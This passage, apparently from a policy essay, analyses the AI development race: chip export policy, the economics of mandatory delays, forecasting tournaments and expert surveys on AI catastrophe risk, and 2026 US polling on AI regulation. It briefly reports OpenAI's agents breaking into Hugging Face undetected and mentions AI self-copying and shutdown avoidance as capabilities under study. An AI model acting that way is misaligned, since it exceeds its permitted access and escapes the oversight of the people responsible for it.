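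The United States could also lengthen its lead by limiting China's supply of advanced chips, which would give American developers more room to be careful. Its policy has been inconsistent. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026, officials had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments. In November the government moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in other countries, and the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to a defence bill, as Lau and colleagues reported. An administration that cared most about winning the race would hardly have approved those sales, so commercial interests evidently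 shape its policy too.

### Would a rule for everyone remove the penalty for caution?

A developer that waits alone loses customers to rivals. If a law makes all developers wait, each keeps most of the customers it would have lost and only receives its income later. Suppose today's developer would gain $20 billion from not waiting, of which $15 billion comes from customers it would otherwise lose and $5 billion from earning money sooner. Under a common rule, it gives up only the $5 billion by waiting, so waiting is worthwhile if it cuts risk by 0.5 percentage points instead of 2. The wait also cuts risk more, because rivals' models are delayed too. In Gan's model, one developer holding back achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would.

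A government rule requiring developers to coordinate on safety would also remove the antitrust risk they face when they do so voluntarily. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over developers' alleged coordination on the pace of AI development.

None of the laws in force regulates the pace of AI development. They require every large developer to publish a safety framework and report incidents, so no company falls behind its competitors by doing those things, but a company that delays a model for a year still bears the full competitive disadvantage of the delay.

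Critics object that rules protect large companies from new competitors. Lawmakers have tried to avoid this by exempting smaller companies. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But a fixed compliance cost still takes the largest share of revenue from the smallest companies covered. If compliance cost $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for a developer at the threshold and about 0.015% for Anthropic. If compliance costs kept new developers out, the race would become safer according to most models of AI races, but customers would have fewer choices and a few companies would hold more power.

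The objection about foreign rivals has little force against the present laws, which cost developers almost nothing, but it is much stronger against a mandatory delay. Suppose that in the example, under a national rule, the American company would lose to foreign developers only a third of the customers it would lose by waiting alone. It would then have $10 billion to gain from speed, and its hurdle would be 1 point, twice as high as under a worldwide rule but half as high as with no rule. A national rule would therefore make caution cheaper for the company even if China imposed no delay.

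The American government worries about military power as well as sales, and a delay of 60 to 90 days, such as Amodei proposed, could use up much of a lead of only a few months. The EU avoids part of this problem by applying its rules to every company that sells in Europe, wherever it is based. But the rules don't reach models kept out of the European market, and a foreign developer or army can keep its most capable models for itself.

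## What forecasters, experts and the public expect

Anyone who estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe has to guess how companies and governments will behave once they can see the danger. We can therefore learn from forecasts, and especially from the reasons people give for them, how far informed people accept the later-correction argument. Public opinion matters because a government is more likely to restrict developers if voters want it to. But we can't infer what developers will do from forecasts or public opinion. Amodei's company, for example, is still building AI even though he puts the chance that it will go very badly at 25%.

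### A forecasting tournament in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before the launch of ChatGPT. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly short-term ones about politics and economics. The other 89 were experts, some of them in AI. Participants discussed their forecasts in teams and could win prizes for writing persuasive reasons.

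The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%.

Some of the optimism came from trust in institutions. One team reported that its optimists thought "regulation and control would develop if/when AI become a risk." Members of another team expected that people would recognise the dangers early enough to prevent many of the imagined disasters, and would never give an AI sole control of nuclear weapons. One of a third team's written reasons was that a human would always stay "in the loop".

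Others in the first team were less confident. They thought the desire for quick profit could lead people, companies and countries to risk the lives of future generations, and that people might discount such a strange threat. One forecaster added that people already have to worry about cancer and car accidents, so they have less reason to prepare for a danger they share with all of humanity. This is almost the opposite of Shah's view that leaders' fear of dying would make them careful. Some participants also expected too little spending on safety because of collective action problems, in which each company or country leaves the expense to the others.

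The 0.38% figure reflects more than trust in institutions, because many participants doubted that sufficiently powerful AI would arrive this century, or thought that killing everyone, including isolated tribes, would be too difficult. In a survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters raised their median estimate from 0.225% to 1% when the organisers told them to assume AGI by 2070. The median among the smaller group of AI experts who answered rose from 2% to 6%.

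Nobody can check these forecasts before 2100, so the organisers rewarded people for correctly predicting one another's answers. In both groups, those who did this best tended to give lower estimates of the danger, but it isn't clear that skill at predicting other people's answers carries over to predicting events decades away. The experts also weren't a neutral sample, since about 42% had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

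### What sceptical and concerned forecasters disagree about

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were much more concerned. It asked them how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the sceptics' median estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%.

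Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. They disagreed about how well society would respond to the danger, which is the central dispute in the later-correction argument. They also disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, and whether killing everyone would remain difficult. The gap could therefore have remained large even if they had fully agreed about society's response.

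The sceptics were calmer largely because they expected more time. Their median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, not far below the concerned group's 40%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low human well-being. Someone who expects governments to have four centuries to correct their mistakes can reasonably trust them to do so, but might be much less calm if they expected governments to have only twenty years.

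Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project. Three of them said one reason was the attention policymakers and the public had paid to AI risk since GPT-4's release that March. They evidently expected this concern to lead to action.

The sceptics mostly found theoretical arguments unpersuasive, but said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. One of the most useful questions was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by only about 5%.

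The institute gave an example of how much a highly informative event might move a sceptic who starts at 1%. The estimate rises to about 3.4% if the event happens and falls to 0.4% if it doesn't. Under the earlier decision rule, that shift can change whether a developer waits. Suppose a year's delay would remove the whole risk. At 1%, neither developer in the table would wait, because their hurdles are 2 and 5 percentage points. At 3.4%, today's developer would wait, but the later one, with its larger prize, would still go ahead.

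### Early forecasts that we can already check

The tournament's superforecasters underestimated how quickly developers would increase their spending. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, while the experts' was $65 million. GPT-4, released in March 2023, probably cost about $60 million to train, though that figure is uncertain. This is some reason to doubt the superforecasters' view of the pace of AI, but only some, because events before a forecast's deadline can show that it predicted too little progress but not that it predicted too much.

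One team noted that forecasters in a separate contest had underestimated AI's progress on most tests in 2022 but overestimated it on the only test somewhat related to safety. One test can't establish a pattern, but the later-correction argument would be much weaker if people regularly underestimated AI's general progress while overestimating progress on safety.

The optimists who expected regulation have been partly right, since the EU and three American states passed laws for frontier developers before any AI catastrophe. But those laws don't limit the pace of development, so it is too early to say whether control will follow regulation.

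The prediction that a human would always stay in the loop has proved less accurate. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, neither company knew at first what was happening, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

### What AI specialists think of the race

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about the race itself. They used a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons, and can then change their answers. The study ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

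The study covered 24 risks, and experts judged the severity only of those they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would add no new measures against AI risks, and again assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

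| Risk | Average severity without new measures (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe without new measures | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

"Competitive dynamics", the study's term for races between developers or states, tied for the highest average severity. The experts also thought modest measures would reduce this risk more than any other in the table, cutting the chance of catastrophe by more than half. But Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely companies and governments were to take those measures, and the later-correction argument depends on that likelihood.

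One expert thought developers would want to avoid "an AI Three Mile Island" because it would turn the public and regulators against them. The expert believed "a little bit of coordination" would be enough. Developers could form a jointly owned insurance company, use it to police one another, and share safety research, much as nuclear companies did after 1979. The expert was less sure that rival countries could do something similar.

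Another expected companies to release models even when they knew internally that serious harm was likely. This expert wrote that car and chemical companies had done so before, and that the pressure would be stronger in AI because the winner might take everything. A third pointed out that racing also leads developers to lobby for weaker rules. These are individual comments, so we can't tell from them how many of the 272 agreed. The comments are compatible, because a company can fear a backlash against its industry and still decide its own next release is worth the risk.

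Experts gave governments and general-purpose AI developers the most responsibility for addressing nearly all the risks. They considered users and the public the most vulnerable, and developers less so, since developers mainly risked lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputation. Saeri and colleagues conclude that developers have weak reasons to act on their responsibility unless outsiders impose costs on them.

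The percentages are probably too high. Experts who volunteer for a study of AI risks may be more worried than those who don't, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. We also can't compare the percentages directly with the tournament's figures, because the tournament counted an event as a catastrophe only if it killed at least a tenth of humanity. The internet takeover that Amodei feared, with hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, would count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study but fall far below the tournament's threshold.

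### What Americans want

By September 2026, many Americans doubted that companies would make AI safe. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. In a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), people generally doubted that companies would manage AI responsibly by themselves and wanted development to slow down but not stop.

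*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) described a third poll, by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) gave the full range of answers. The table summarises the questions on speed and regulation.

| Pollster and final day | Sample | Question, in summary | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
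| Reuters/Ipsos, 20 September | 1,277 adults | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad, the rest unsure or no answer |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 20 September | 1,277 adults | Which matters more, safe and responsible development or staying ahead of other countries? | 73% safety, 23% staying ahead |
| AP-NORC, 28 September | 2,140 adults | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
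| Reuters/Ipsos, 5 October | 3,526 registered voters | Do you support stricter government regulation of AI? | 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans do |

Poll results on AI depend on how the question is worded. When Reuters/Ipsos asked people to choose between safety and staying ahead, they chose safety by three to one. But in a CBS News poll, most people said the United States must develop AI faster than China. A politician could honestly cite the first poll to support a slowdown and the second to oppose one.

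These questions also left out the downsides of a slowdown. Someone may support a slower pace in a survey but object when a useful product arrives a year late or a pension fund loses money. OpenAI's sales grew over the summer despite any distrust among customers.

### Did the incidents of July 2026 change public opinion?

High concern after July doesn't show that the incidents caused it, because concern may have been just as high before. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October, 62% of voters said AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk, about the same share as when the question was asked in August 2025, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*.

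The break-in at Hugging Face, the resignations and the developers' own calls for a slower pace made no noticeable difference to answers on this question. Inattention probably doesn't explain this, because 69% of people in the September poll said they had followed the news about those calls. Perhaps most people who could easily imagine AI getting out of control already did so in 2025.

Answers to a second repeated question did change. *對AI疑慮升高？*, in the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網, reports that the share of voters who thought the government should not use AI to choose military targets rose from 49% in August 2025 to 57% in October 2026. An eight-point increase is unlikely to be chance in polls of this size. But Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department over autonomous weapons also took place between the two polls, and seems a more likely cause than the July incidents.

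Reuters/Ipsos also found in September that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. Both polls came after the break-in. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll* gives the September poll a margin of error of 3 points, so the rise could easily be chance.

Political pressure can grow even when the number of worried people stays the same, if those people care more about the issue when they vote. The November exit poll suggests that many voters cared about AI, but without an earlier poll we can't tell whether their number had grown.

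Neither party had won the public's trust on AI before the election. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Both parties could therefore still gain by taking up the issue. Trump has shown little interest in it, but Republicans in Congress may have more reason to act. The Democrats would need some Republican votes to override a veto of a law that tightened AI regulation. Since 61% of Republican voters favour stricter regulation, those Republicans could support the law without defying most of their party's voters.
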